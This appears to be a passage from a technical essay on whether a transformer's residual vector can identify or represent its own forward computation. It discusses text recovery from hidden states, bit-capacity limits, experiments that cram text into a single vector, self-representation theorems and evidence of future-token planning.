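Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text from the residual vectors at every position of one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on one candidate token after another until one produces that vector. Once the first token is known, the vector at the second position depends only on the second token, so SIPIT repeats the search there, and so on through the text. For a text of n tokens this takes at most n·V trials. In practice it takes far fewer, because SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

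On GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski built a different gradient method that uses the same input (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026), and it recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. When they ran the released SIPIT code on 100 prompts, it recovered all of them and was much faster than their own method.

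SIPIT's search is manageable because it has the vectors at all positions. For a 20-token text, each vector has to determine only one token, so GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens requires at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. With only the last vector, trial and error would have to search 50,257²⁰ possible texts, roughly 10⁹⁴, with no way to confirm the first token before guessing the other 19. Nikolaou and colleagues note that recovery from the last vector is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. Later papers do not always keep this distinction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), for example, describes SIPIT as reconstructing the prompt from the last-token vector.

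Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to recover a text from a model's vectors. From the last vector of a small model trained to predict the next token, the decoders recovered about 5% of a 512-token text, hardly more than from an untrained model. Each text could still have a different vector, since distinct vectors can be extremely hard to decode. A vector identifies its text if some decoder could eventually recover the text from it, even by searching through every possible text.

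### When the bits run out

Real vectors have finite precision. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(d·b) different values. Once there are more texts than values, some texts must share a vector, whatever the weights and however long the training. The two quantities are equal when

n = d·b / log₂(V).

Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, so with 16-bit numbers its residual vector has 65,536 bits. Specifying an arbitrary token from its vocabulary of 128,256 takes 16.97 bits, so the vector has enough bits for about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. At 3,863 tokens, there are about 16,000 possible texts for every possible vector, and each further token multiplies that figure by 128,256. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, which can contain 2.2 million bits, about 34 times the vector's nominal capacity.

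| | GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Number count (state ÷ vector) | 221,000 | 2.2 billion |
| Bits needed to identify the state | 16,000 | 2.2 million |
| Nominal bits in one 16-bit vector | 12,288 | 65,536 |
| Information count (state ÷ vector) | 1.3 | 34 |

The number count for Llama is based on 32 layers, attention heads of 128 numbers, and 8d numbers per layer apart from the attention patterns. The vector is too small by a factor of billions by that count, but only by a factor of 34 when measured in bits. With 32-bit numbers, GPT-2 small's vector would have 24,576 nominal bits, more than its full context requires.

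These are upper limits, and the usable precision may be lower than the storage format suggests. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives a more general limit. If a model cannot distinguish values closer together than ε, and its input vectors stay within distance r of zero, it can tell apart at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(d·m) inputs made up of m vectors. For a single vector, log₂(1 + 2r/ε) replaces b. A 16-bit number provides 16 useful bits only if the model uses the whole range of values and responds to the smallest steps. The theorem simplifies by assuming evenly spaced steps, whereas floating-point numbers are more finely spaced near zero.

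Past the threshold, the vector can still narrow down the text. At Llama's full context it has half a bit for each token. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives a limit on the share of tokens that an attacker can recover on average. If all tokens are equally likely, the share is at most

(I + 1) / log₂(V),

where I is the average number of bits that the available data reveals about each token. If the tokens are also independent, I cannot exceed half a bit here, which gives just under 9%. A vector that stored every 34th token exactly and nothing else would achieve 3%. The best possible result for random text therefore lies between 3% and 9%.

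### Quantised models

Developers often quantise models, storing their numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Quantised weights can take only certain values, and the set of all those values also has measure zero. A proof that collisions occur only on a set of measure zero therefore does not rule them out in a quantised model. The same objection technically applies to every model on a real computer, which is why von Strauss describes the theorem as an idealisation. Because the theorem does not apply to quantised models, whether they have collisions is an empirical question, and Lozeve's conclusion that they will not be injective does not follow.

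Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after quantising the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4-mini to 8 and 4 bits. The closest vectors in each model's last layer were further apart than at full precision. SIPIT also recovered every ten-token prompt they tried on 4-bit versions of Llama and Mistral.

Rounding the vectors themselves is a harsher test, because it directly reduces how many values they can take. Von Strauss ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at its normal precision on a large set of prompts drawn from 100,000 film reviews and web texts, then rounded the stored last-token vectors. No vectors collided at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 pairs collided at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

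These collisions happened even though the vectors had far more bits than they needed to tell the prompts apart. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 4 bits each has 16,384 nominal bits, enough for 965 arbitrary tokens, and giving 100,000 prompts a different number each takes only 17 bits. However, the rounding was crude. Von Strauss divided each layer's range, set by its largest value, into equal steps, and notes that outliers can make such steps coarser than they need to be.

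He also derived a condition under which rounding is safe. Rounding to steps of size δ moves each number by at most δ/2, and so moves a vector of d numbers by at most √d·δ/2. Two vectors cannot meet if each moves less than half the distance between them. If m is the smallest distance between any two vectors, rounding is therefore safe when

δ < m/√d.

For Llama's width, √d is 64, so the condition requires the largest value in a layer to be less than about 2m at 8 bits and about m/8 at 4 bits. The measured distances met the 8-bit condition throughout the model but failed the 4-bit condition in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. So the number of texts a vector can distinguish in practice depends on both the number of bits and how evenly the model spreads out its vectors.

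### Predictable text

The threshold of 3,860 tokens assumes that any token can follow any other with equal probability. Real text is more predictable. Suppose that each token contains H bits of information on average, given the tokens before it. For long texts, roughly 2^(n·H) of the Vⁿ possibilities then account for nearly all the probability, and if the vector has to distinguish only those, the threshold becomes

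n = d·b / H.

A language model's perplexity gives an overestimate of H. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to 3 bits per token, and at that rate Llama's 65,536 bits would cover about 21,800 tokens. To cover the full context of 131,072 tokens, H would have to fall to half a bit per token, which is a perplexity of about 1.4. A server log or a document pasted in many times might be that predictable, but few ordinary documents are.

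The same reasoning applies to text that the model generates. Each sampled token adds, on average, as many bits as the entropy of the model's output probabilities. A long reply in which the model assigned every token a probability close to 1 therefore adds little information to the state, although it adds as many numbers as any other reply of that length.

The longer threshold gives a weaker guarantee, because less likely texts may have to share vectors. An identifying representation must differ for every possible state, including those that random strings of tokens produce, so its limit remains 3,860 tokens.

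To reach the longer threshold, a vector would also need an efficient code that, like a file compression program, uses few bits for expected words and more for surprising ones. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't directly reward such a code. Badger obtained something like it by training autoencoders, which must reproduce a whole text from one vector. The best recovered over 90% of the tokens in 512-token web texts, but training on random tokens made no progress. Lack of space was probably not the reason, because with the vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens that Badger mostly used, 512 random tokens contain about 6,700 bits, well under the 16,384 nominal bits of a 1,024-number vector at 16-bit precision.

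## How much can one vector be made to carry?

A residual vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 nominal bits, but changing some of them may not affect the model's output. Researchers estimate how many bits are usable by searching for a vector that makes a model produce a chosen text, then lengthening the text until the search fails.

### Cramming a text into a vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each text, aiming for a language model to write out the text from that vector alone. They kept the model's weights fixed and put the vector in front of the text, where the first token's embedding would normally go. The vector started as random numbers. At each training step, the model read the vector and then the text, predicting each token in turn, and an optimiser adjusted the vector's d numbers to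 raise the probability the model gave to the correct tokens. Training ran for up to 5,000 steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes per text for the larger models.

The researchers used three measures. Decoding capacity is the longest text for which the model predicts more than 99% of the tokens correctly. Token gain is the number of tokens the model gets right with the vector, minus the number it gets right without it. Information gain is the drop in cross-entropy, the total number of bits by which the text surprises the model:

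information gain = H(text) − H(text, given the vector)

Decoding capacity depends partly on how well the model predicts English text, while the other two measures isolate what the vector adds. All three use teacher forcing, which means the model receives the correct earlier tokens even where it predicted them wrongly.

With passages from old books, Llama 3.1 8B passed the 99% test at 1,568 tokens, a little over a thousand English words. The next length on the researchers' list was 2,048. Pythia-160M, a much smaller and older model, reached 80 tokens. Books from the same collection were in Pythia's training data and possibly in Llama's, so the researchers also tried fan fiction published after October 2024. The results were almost identical, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also reports that one optimised vector can make a frozen model reproduce a text word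 for word.

The table gives the results for books and for random words, with the share of the vector's nominal bits that the information gain represents.

| Model | Width | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Bits gained, books | Nominal bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 12,288 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 72 | 431 | 16,384 | 2.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 32,768 | 2.4% |
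| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 32,768 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 49,152 | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 65,536 | 7.4% |

### A fixed allowance of bits

Llama 3.1 8B reproduced only half as many tokens of random words as of book text, but the information gain was nearly the same, about 4,500 bits compared with 4,900. Random words are harder to predict, so each token requires more bits. When texts were too long to reproduce, the vector still lowered their cross-entropy by a roughly constant amount. A vector therefore seems to have a limited capacity in bits, and the number of tokens it can hold depends on how predictable they are.

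The random texts may make the models look slightly better than they are. Kuratov and colleagues drew whole words from a list of 100,000, and when a word spans several tokens, the first ones help to predict the rest. Tokens drawn directly from the vocabulary would have been harder to predict.

Cross-entropy is also the size to which an ideal compression program could shrink the text using the model's predictions. For 1,568 tokens of a book, that is 4,900 bits, or about 600 bytes. The plain text takes up roughly 6,500 bytes and the vector takes up 8,192, so storing the vector uses more disk space than storing the text. Spread evenly over the vector's 4,096 numbers, 4,900 bits comes to 1.2 bits each, enough to distinguish little more than two values, although each number is stored in 16 bits.

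Kuratov and colleagues express the used share of capacity in tokens, which gives a higher figure. Llama 3.1 8B's token gain on books was 1,094, or 28% of the roughly 3,860 arbitrary tokens that 65,536 bits could specify. But tokens from a book contain far fewer bits than arbitrary ones, so the 7% figure is a better measure of how much of the vector's information capacity is used.

They also report that the 8B model uses its vector much better than the 3B model, although both have the same nominal capacity. Their table of models gives both a width of 4,096. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the 3B model's width as 3,072. With that figure, the 3B model's share rises from 5.0% to 6.7%, which removes most of the difference between the two models.

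Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 512 tokens from a single vector and 7,168 from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. Earlier text in the context makes little difference to how much a vector can hold. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which SmolLM2-1.7B read up to 1,024 ordinary tokens before the crammed passage. The vector still held about 360 tokens, compared with 335 when there was no other text.

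### One wrong token at the start

An accuracy of 99% over 1,568 tokens allows about 15 errors. Teacher forcing hides their effect because the model receives the correct token after each mistake. When the model generates the text by itself, it has to continue from its own errors.

Tarasov and colleagues repeated the original procedure with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,568-token passages. Accuracy was 99.96% with teacher forcing but averaged 40% in free generation. The spread was so wide that most passages must have been either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. In a related test of vectors that had reached about 99% accuracy, the errors were nearly always in the first or second token. These tokens are the hardest because the model has little or no earlier text to help it, and a mistake there spoils everything after it.

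Their own method, progressive cramming, requires every token to be right. It fits the vector to the first token, then adds tokens one at a time, adjusting the vector after each until all of them are right. It stops when the optimiser can't add another token within its allotted steps. Llama 3.1 8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, with large variation between passages, and gained about 4,400 bits. This is 6.7% of the nominal capacity, so the original estimate holds up reasonably well under a much stricter test.

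The same experiments also show that these figures are lower bounds, because the search can miss a suitable vector. Kuratov and colleagues adjusted Pythia-1.4B's vector with a learning rate of 0.01 and gained 793 bits. With a rate of 0.5, Tarasov and colleagues gained 1,639 bits and reproduced 430 tokens perfectly. That is slightly more than they obtained from Llama 3.2 1B, which has the same width and had seemed far superior in the earlier study. At least for this pair of models, the earlier difference may have come mostly from the search rather than from undertraining, which Kuratov and colleagues had suggested as a possible reason for poor use of the vector.

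Tarasov and colleagues also tried expressing each vector in terms of 256 adjustable coordinates instead of optimising its numbers directly. They fitted the directions of those coordinates to each text as well, so the set of possible vectors stayed the same and only the optimiser's route changed. For SmolLM2-1.7B, this raised the amount one vector carried from 335 tokens to 957, and from 1,208 bits to 3,271, about 10% of the vector's nominal capacity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best method was to optimise the vector's numbers directly while keeping activations in the first four layers close to those for ordinary text. This gained 5,605 bits, or 8.6% of nominal capacity.

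Information gain is an imprecise measure of what a vector holds. To reproduce a text, the model only has to rank each correct token first, but information gain also increases with the model's confidence in those tokens. With one altered training objective, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 1,557 tokens perfectly while its information gain was only 2,141 bits. Searches so far have found vectors that use roughly a fiftieth to a tenth of their nominal bits, and better searches may find vectors that use more.

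### Counting the vectors a model can tell apart

The experiments give a lower limit on capacity. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, by Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, uses a packing argument to give an upper limit.

It starts from the limit of (1 + 2r/ε)^(d·m) on the number of inputs that a model can tell apart, where m is the number of input vectors, r is the largest size of their entries and ε is the smallest step the model can distinguish. Under greedy decoding each input leads to exactly one output, so the model cannot produce more different texts than this. There are Vⁿ texts of n tokens, so some of them must be out of reach once

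n > m·d·log(1 + 2r/ε) / log(V).

A text is accessible if some input makes the model produce it. The formula gives an upper limit on the length at which every text can be accessible, and this limit grows in proportion to the number of input vectors.

For Llama 3.2 1B, they estimated r at 41 and set ε at 2⁻¹⁰, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in a common 16-bit format. Each number in the vector then has about 84,000 distinguishable values, or 16.4 bits. The model has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the limit is about 1,970 tokens per vector.

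The argument also predicts a sudden failure. Beyond the limit, the accessible share of texts is at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(d·m) / Vⁿ,

and each additional token divides this by V. With Llama's vocabulary, three tokens past the limit leave at most about one text in 2 × 10¹⁵ accessible.

Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction by compressing texts into one to five vectors, using 20 texts at each length. They counted a success only when the model reproduced the text exactly in free generation. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then fell steeply, for both book passages and random tokens. The length at which half the texts succeeded grew almost exactly linearly with the number of vectors.

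But the drop came much earlier than the formula's limit. Across seven models, the theoretical limit per vector was between 7.8 and 20.4 times the measured figure for books. The experiments therefore show the predicted shape, but at lengths where the packing argument alone would still allow every text. Random strings failed sooner than book passages, so the gap for them would be even larger.

Two of the argument's simplifications explain part of the gap. The first is the assumption that the vectors fill the available space evenly. Some of a vector's numbers vary over a wide range and others hardly vary, but the formula gives every number the widest range. When the researchers estimated each number's range separately, using 10,000 random prompts, the gap shrank to between 6.1 and 15.3.

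The other simplification is that every token has an equal share of the space. The vectors that lead to a common token probably occupy a larger region than those that lead to a rare one, and unequal regions make long texts harder to reach. If a vocabulary has two tokens and each has half the space, each further token halves the region that leads to a given text. If one token has three quarters of the space and the other a quarter, the region for a typical text, with equal numbers of both, shrinks by an average factor of √(3/4 × 1/4) ≈ 0.43 per token, so it becomes too small to distinguish after fewer tokens. With both corrections, the gap was between 4.6 and 10.8.

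Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the search. A ratio of 14.3 for Llama 3.2 1B implies a measured capacity of about 138 tokens per vector, but progressive cramming reproduced 402 tokens perfectly from one vector of the same model. The limit may also be too high, because it assumes that the model responds to every step of size ε.

Many different vectors can also encode the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues compressed one text several times from different random starting points, the resulting vectors were hardly more similar than vectors for different texts. Points on a straight line between two of them produced errors, so the solutions did not form a single region in which any mixture would work. If Llama 3.1 8B's vector has 65,536 bits and holds 4,900 bits of information about the text, there are on average about 2^60,000 bit patterns for each text, which an efficient code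 would use for other texts.

A second theorem drops the restriction on the number of input vectors. The total number of accessible texts is still finite if the model cannot distinguish two inputs, of any length, whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution. This assumption is stronger than limited precision. To illustrate it, Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed at some greater length. This is weak support, since models often fail at lengths they were not trained on for reasons unrelated to capacity.

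### Reproducing a text and using it

A vector that stores a text also identifies the full forward state of a run on that text, so a crammed vector has enough usable capacity to identify that state for texts that fit within its budget.

But the vector encodes only the text. While processing 1,568 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B computes about 2.9 billion numbers, including attention patterns and MLP activations. The optimiser stores none of these in the vector, and the experiments don't require the model to recover them from it. The model computes new values as it generates the text. The vector is also an input, which the optimiser chooses over up to thousands of trial runs before the computation starts. A model representing its own state would have to form the vector during the run, with no optimiser to correct it.

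How much a vector can carry also depends on how many layers are left to decode it. A crammed vector enters before the first layer, so every layer can help. When Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first layer and briefly repaired the cut model, a vector of the same width held 97 tokens instead of 1,438. A residual vector near the top of a model also has few layers left to decode it, although those layers do a different job from the first one. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text (2026)*, on compressing the output of software tools for AI agents, makes the general point that usable information depends on both the encoder and the model that receives it.

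Mezentsev and Oseledets, in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found that a frozen model can produce hundreds of accurate tokens in a single parallel pass from just two learned vectors. The model evidently doesn't need to decode a long text token by token, reading back its own earlier output.

It is less clear whether the model can do anything else with the text. Tarasov and colleagues placed a crammed vector before multiple-choice questions and left the original question in the context. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would give 25%. On a test that required written answers, models given a crammed vector produced almost nothing usable, while a random vector in the same place did little harm.

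They then blocked attention to the crammed vector in selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but left the model unable to reproduce the text. Blocking it in the late layers had little effect on either accuracy or reproduction, even though those layers attended to the vector most. The model was apparently decoding the text in its early layers, through the same interactions that disrupted its performance on other tasks.

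The researchers conclude that cramming makes the model recite a text without giving it content it can use flexibly. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The original question was always present, so the test measured how much the vector interfered. A model might still be able to answer some questions from a crammed vector alone. A readable representation would have to let the model do this without interfering.

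### Vectors from ordinary text

Cho and colleagues estimated how much information the residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B holds in normal use, when no optimiser is packing information into it. They ran 262,144 text samples through the model and collected residual vectors from each layer at tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 1,024. For each combination of layer and position, they trained an autoencoder to convert a vector into 8,192 binary values and rebuild the vector from them. Training also pushed each binary value to be predictable and independent of the others, so that the sum of their entropies would estimate the number of bits needed to describe the vectors. The estimates were accurate on artificial vectors of known entropy.

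In every layer, the estimated entropy rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. Deeper layers reached higher values and levelled off later. Cho and colleagues interpret this to mean that each layer has a fixed bandwidth, and therefore an implicit context window. In their interpretation, new information displaces or distorts the old once a layer reaches its limit, and deeper layers have wider windows because more attention blocks have added information from earlier positions.

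The estimates all stayed below 700 bits, about 2% of the vector's nominal 32,768 bits and a third of what Kuratov and colleagues stored in an input vector of the same model. At 3 bits per token, a text of 1,024 tokens contains about 3,000 bits, so 700 bits could not record all of it.

These bits describe only an approximation of each vector. In a related compression test in four of the layers, the rebuilt vectors had cosine similarities of 0.68 to 0.86 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The missing detail may include the small differences that link each vector to its text, so the levelling-off doesn't contradict the finding by Nikolaou and colleagues that ordinary vectors remain distinct. It suggests that the large, easily described part of the vector stops growing, while the remainder may still contain some information about the earlier text.

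It may not be a limit on bandwidth either. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues gave the model film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, preceded by varying numbers of solved examples. More examples made the input longer, but the estimated entropy at the final token was lower. If a layer simply filled up with text, its entropy would not fall as the input grew. The researchers suggest that the examples help the model remove information irrelevant to the task.

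This fits the models' training objective, which rewards a vector only for helping to predict the next token and later ones. Low use of the vector in ordinary processing is therefore weak evidence about how much it could hold.

*Rep2Text (2025)* shows that the topic and general meaning of a text are easier to recover from ordinary vectors than its exact wording. The researchers trained adapters that pass the last-token vector from layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B to a second copy of the model, which then tries to write out the original text. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.60 for 8-token texts to 0.36 for 64-token texts, while measures of topic and meaning fell more slowly. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, ROUGE-1 was 0.46 at 16 tokens and 0.30 at both 128 and 256, but the topic score never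 dropped below 0.68. A better decoder might recover more of the wording, but one would expect a model trained on prediction to preserve topic better, since topic usually matters more to the next word than the exact phrasing of a sentence 200 tokens earlier.

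## Can one part of a computation represent the whole of it?

A residual vector has far fewer numbers than the computation around it, and for long texts it has too few bits as well. Whether a part can completely represent the whole that contains it depends on how the two are connected as well as on their sizes, as an ordinary clock illustrates.

The hour hand is only one part of a clock, but its angle is enough to tell the time to the minute. It moves half a degree a minute, so anyone who can tell its 720 positions apart can work out where the minute hand is. If the hour hand instead jumps once an hour, it has only 12 positions, and 60 different times share each one. If someone can turn the minute hand separately, even a smoothly moving hour hand no longer shows where the minute hand is.

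### The counting argument

Let W be the set of states the whole can reach, and P the set of states of the part that a decoder can tell apart. Each state w of the whole determines a state of the part, f(w). If P has fewer members than W, then two different states of the whole, w and w′, must have f(w) = f(w′). A decoder that receives only the part can't tell which of the two occurred.

Whether one vector can identify the whole computation depends on how many states the model can reach, not on how many values it computes. For a three-token text, GPT-2 small computes about 277,000 numbers, but the tokens determine all of them, so the model can reach only 50,257³ states, about 10¹⁴. Telling these states apart takes 47 bits, and a residual stream vector of 16-bit values has 12,288. If the numbers could vary independently, specifying them at 16 bits each would take 4.4 million bits. In Llama 3.1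 8B at full context, there are on average about 2^2,160,000 possible texts for each possible vector of 16-bit values, so an identifying representation is impossible. A readable representation, from which later layers could extract every fact about the state, is also impossible because it would identify the state.

Even when P is at least as large as W, the part may not represent the whole. Before the first attention block, GPT-2's vector at the third token has more than enough bits to encode all three tokens, but it contains no information about the first two. The injectivity theorem is needed to show that vectors at later layers almost surely differ for different texts.

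The size of P also depends on the decoder. The best search so far stored about 5,600 bits in one input vector of Llama 3.1 8B. If the model could use no more than that, it would be unable to distinguish some states once texts passed about 330 arbitrary tokens, instead of 3,860. The true limit is probably higher, since searches can miss suitable vectors.

The vector is also part of the state that it would represent. With an identifying representation, this doesn't lead to an endless series of copies within copies. The decoder already has the vector, so the vector doesn't need to contain a copy of itself.

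Physicists have a version of the counting argument. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The result covers classical and quantum systems, deterministic or not. Mayburov (2002), in *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism*, states the condition more clearly. An observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole system if both leave the observer in the same state. For the classical case, he attributes this to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary) than the whole system.

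That reason works for a thermometer in a room full of air, where the molecules can move in countless ways without changing the reading. In a transformer, the text fixes the attention patterns and activations outside the vector, so only the choice of tokens is free. The condition therefore holds when there are more possible texts of a given length than the vector can distinguish, and it can fail for shorter texts.

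### A row that is missing from every table

Other proofs of incomplete self-representation don't rely on size. Suppose a system has three states, and in each state it holds a yes-or-no answer about each of the three states.

| | About state 1 | About state 2 | About state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held in state 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Held in state 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Held in state 3 | no | no | no |

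The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is "no, yes, no". Reversing each answer gives "yes, no, yes", which is not a row of the table because it differs from the first row in the first place, the second row in the second place and the third row in the third. Adding it as a fourth row, with a fourth column, creates a new diagonal and a new missing row.

In *Scaling Doesn't Fix the Self-Model Problem*, technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack applies this construction to AI, arguing that a model's representation of itself always has a blind spot that more parameters or training cannot remove. A companion article, *Representational Incompleteness*, gives the theorem. A self-model is any function s, where s(a)(a′) is how the system represents state a′ when it is in state a. Let f be any rule that changes every possible answer, as swapping yes and no does. Then the list of values f(s(a)(a)),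 one for each state a, is never a row of s. Spivack has checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The theorem is correct, and it applies to a transformer because one could arrange any model's answers about its states in such a table. But the missing row lists answers about every possible state, whereas a complete self-representation only has to capture the system's actual state. In the example, the three rows all differ, so each one identifies its state. The table is complete in that sense, even though it contains only three of the eight possible lists of answers to three yes-or-no questions.

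If the correct answer to a question is defined as the opposite of whatever a model answers, the model cannot answer correctly, however large it is. This rules out one contrived kind of self-prediction, but it does not settle whether a vector can represent the attention patterns and activations of the current run.

In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) applies the same diagonal argument to physical measurement. The entries in the table are measurement outcomes, and the rule that changes every entry is the disturbance that measuring causes. If a system could make every measurement on itself, including the one built from the altered diagonal, some outcome would have to differ from itself, so Svozil concludes that self-inspection has a limit.

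Svozil's argument requires every measurement to change what it measures. He acknowledges that in classical physics the change can in principle be arbitrarily small, as when a very light pendulum responds to a very heavy one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum, because the two systems must exchange at least one quantum. Svozil's premise does not hold in a transformer, because an attention head reads the residual stream without error and without changing it, though it may write something new afterwards.

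Self-reference is not a barrier by itself either, because a program can print its own complete description. Svozil proves this, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) illustrates it with a short Python program.

### Learning about oneself by observation

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves the most general of these results. The result applies to any finite physical system that exchanges information with its surroundings across a boundary. Such a system contains components that turn readings into meaningful results. The paper calls them quantum reference frames, by analogy with a metre stick, which turns a position into a length. It proves that a system cannot use such a component to determine the component's own size, the full function it computes, or the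 function of any other component.

The proof compares the number of bits a component receives with the number needed to specify it. A component that receives m bits can distinguish at most 2^m inputs. Specifying the component takes many more bits, and in the proof's simplest case that number grows as m²·log₂(m), which is about 66,000 bits for m = 100. The component therefore never receives enough bits to specify it, so it cannot determine what function it computes.

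Fields and colleagues ask whether a part of a machine could discover which of many possible machines it belongs to. It is plausible that a part of a transformer could not. A layer of GPT-2 small has about 7 million weights, and a component could not infer them from an input vector of 768 numbers. But the full forward state excludes the weights, and the decoder of an identifying representation already has them. For one trained model, there is only one possible machine, and the unknown is which text it is processing.

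Fields and colleagues write in their abstract that adding capabilities to one part of a system cannot "lead to a complete meta-level representation of the system as a whole". In the main text they make a narrower claim, that a system can have a model of itself but cannot build one from its own observations or test it against them. A self-model can still come from outside supervision. Gradient descent is supervision of this kind, because the training software has access to every weight and activation.

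Their example of a neural network is compatible with an identifying representation. They say a unit's activation encodes the network's input as processed by all the units before it, and is available only to the units after it. Their result is more relevant to whether a model could rely on a readable self-representation. A later layer that receives a summary of an earlier head's work has no independent copy of that work, so it cannot check the summary during the run, even if training has made the summary accurate.

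These general proofs place no limit on an identifying representation beyond the one set by the counting argument. A readable representation faces two further difficulties, both caused by the way a transformer runs its layers.

### Layers that have not run yet

The residual vector after layer k contains what layers 1 to k have written. Layers k+1 to L have not yet run at that position, so the vector can hold only a prediction of the attention patterns and activations they will produce.

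A vector that identifies the text also identifies what the later layers will compute, because the text and the weights fully determine those layers. For the vector to contain a readable forecast, the first k of a model's L layers would have to obtain the results of all L. Parts of this may be easy. Oskin found that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of its input, which suggests that a simple calculation could predict much of the next layer's output. The remaining quarter is harder to predict, and errors in forecasting one layer carry over to the next.

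Most research on such forecasts looks for words the model will write later, which are easy to check. These words come from computation at later positions as well as in later layers. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one residual vector in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, contains information about tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The researchers inserted the vector at "in" into an unrelated prompt at the same layer, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the model still produced "York" after "New".

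Ordinary prompts did not draw out this information well, but a prompt of ten vectors trained for the purpose worked better. With it, the transplanted vector led to the same later tokens as the original run more than 48% of the time at some layers. The middle layers gave the best results. A baseline that predicts each token from the one before it scored 20.1%.

The test overstates how informative the vector was in two ways. The decoder received the correct intervening tokens, so it already had "New" when it had to produce "York". The researchers also sampled only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy for the token after next was 95% where the model was over 90% confident in its next-token prediction, but only 26% where its confidence was below 30%. Still, the vector more than doubled the score of the baseline, which also had the preceding token. The model's own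 remaining layers did most of the decoding, so the result is better evidence of a readable forecast than one from a separately trained decoder would be.

In ordinary text, such forecasts seem to fade quickly. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear decoders to predict the token k positions ahead from one vector. In all three models they tested, the decoders predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. They trained the decoders on only 1,000 sequences, so a stronger decoder might be able to predict further ahead.

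Models can retain more when a task requires it. Ma and Rui also used rhyming couplets such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright, / and hoped that dawn would end the night," where the second rhyme comes on average about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest models, a linear decoder predicted the second rhyme much better from the vector at the break than from vectors at the positions that followed, so information about the rhyme was present before the model wrote any of the second line.

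To test whether the models used this forecast, the researchers replaced the vector at the line break with one from a run that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme 63% of the time at layer 33, with a range of 40% to 90% across the five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of this information from the rhyming word to the line break. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the same replacement had almost no effect at any layer, so their later layers did not use the forecast at the line break, even though an outside decoder could read it. Replacing the vector at the rhyming word worked throughout, so these models evidently retrieved the rhyme from that word when they needed it.

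Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future token is weak evidence of planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a decoder can predict many later tokens even if the model has planned nothing. They looked instead for representations of a future word that affect what the model writes before it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". At "is", they found features (patterns of activity linked to a concept) representing "accountant" in Qwen3 models. Suppressing these features made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had originally got right, and amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely in cases they had got wrong. The same interventions had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", perhaps because the models favour the more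 common article anyway.

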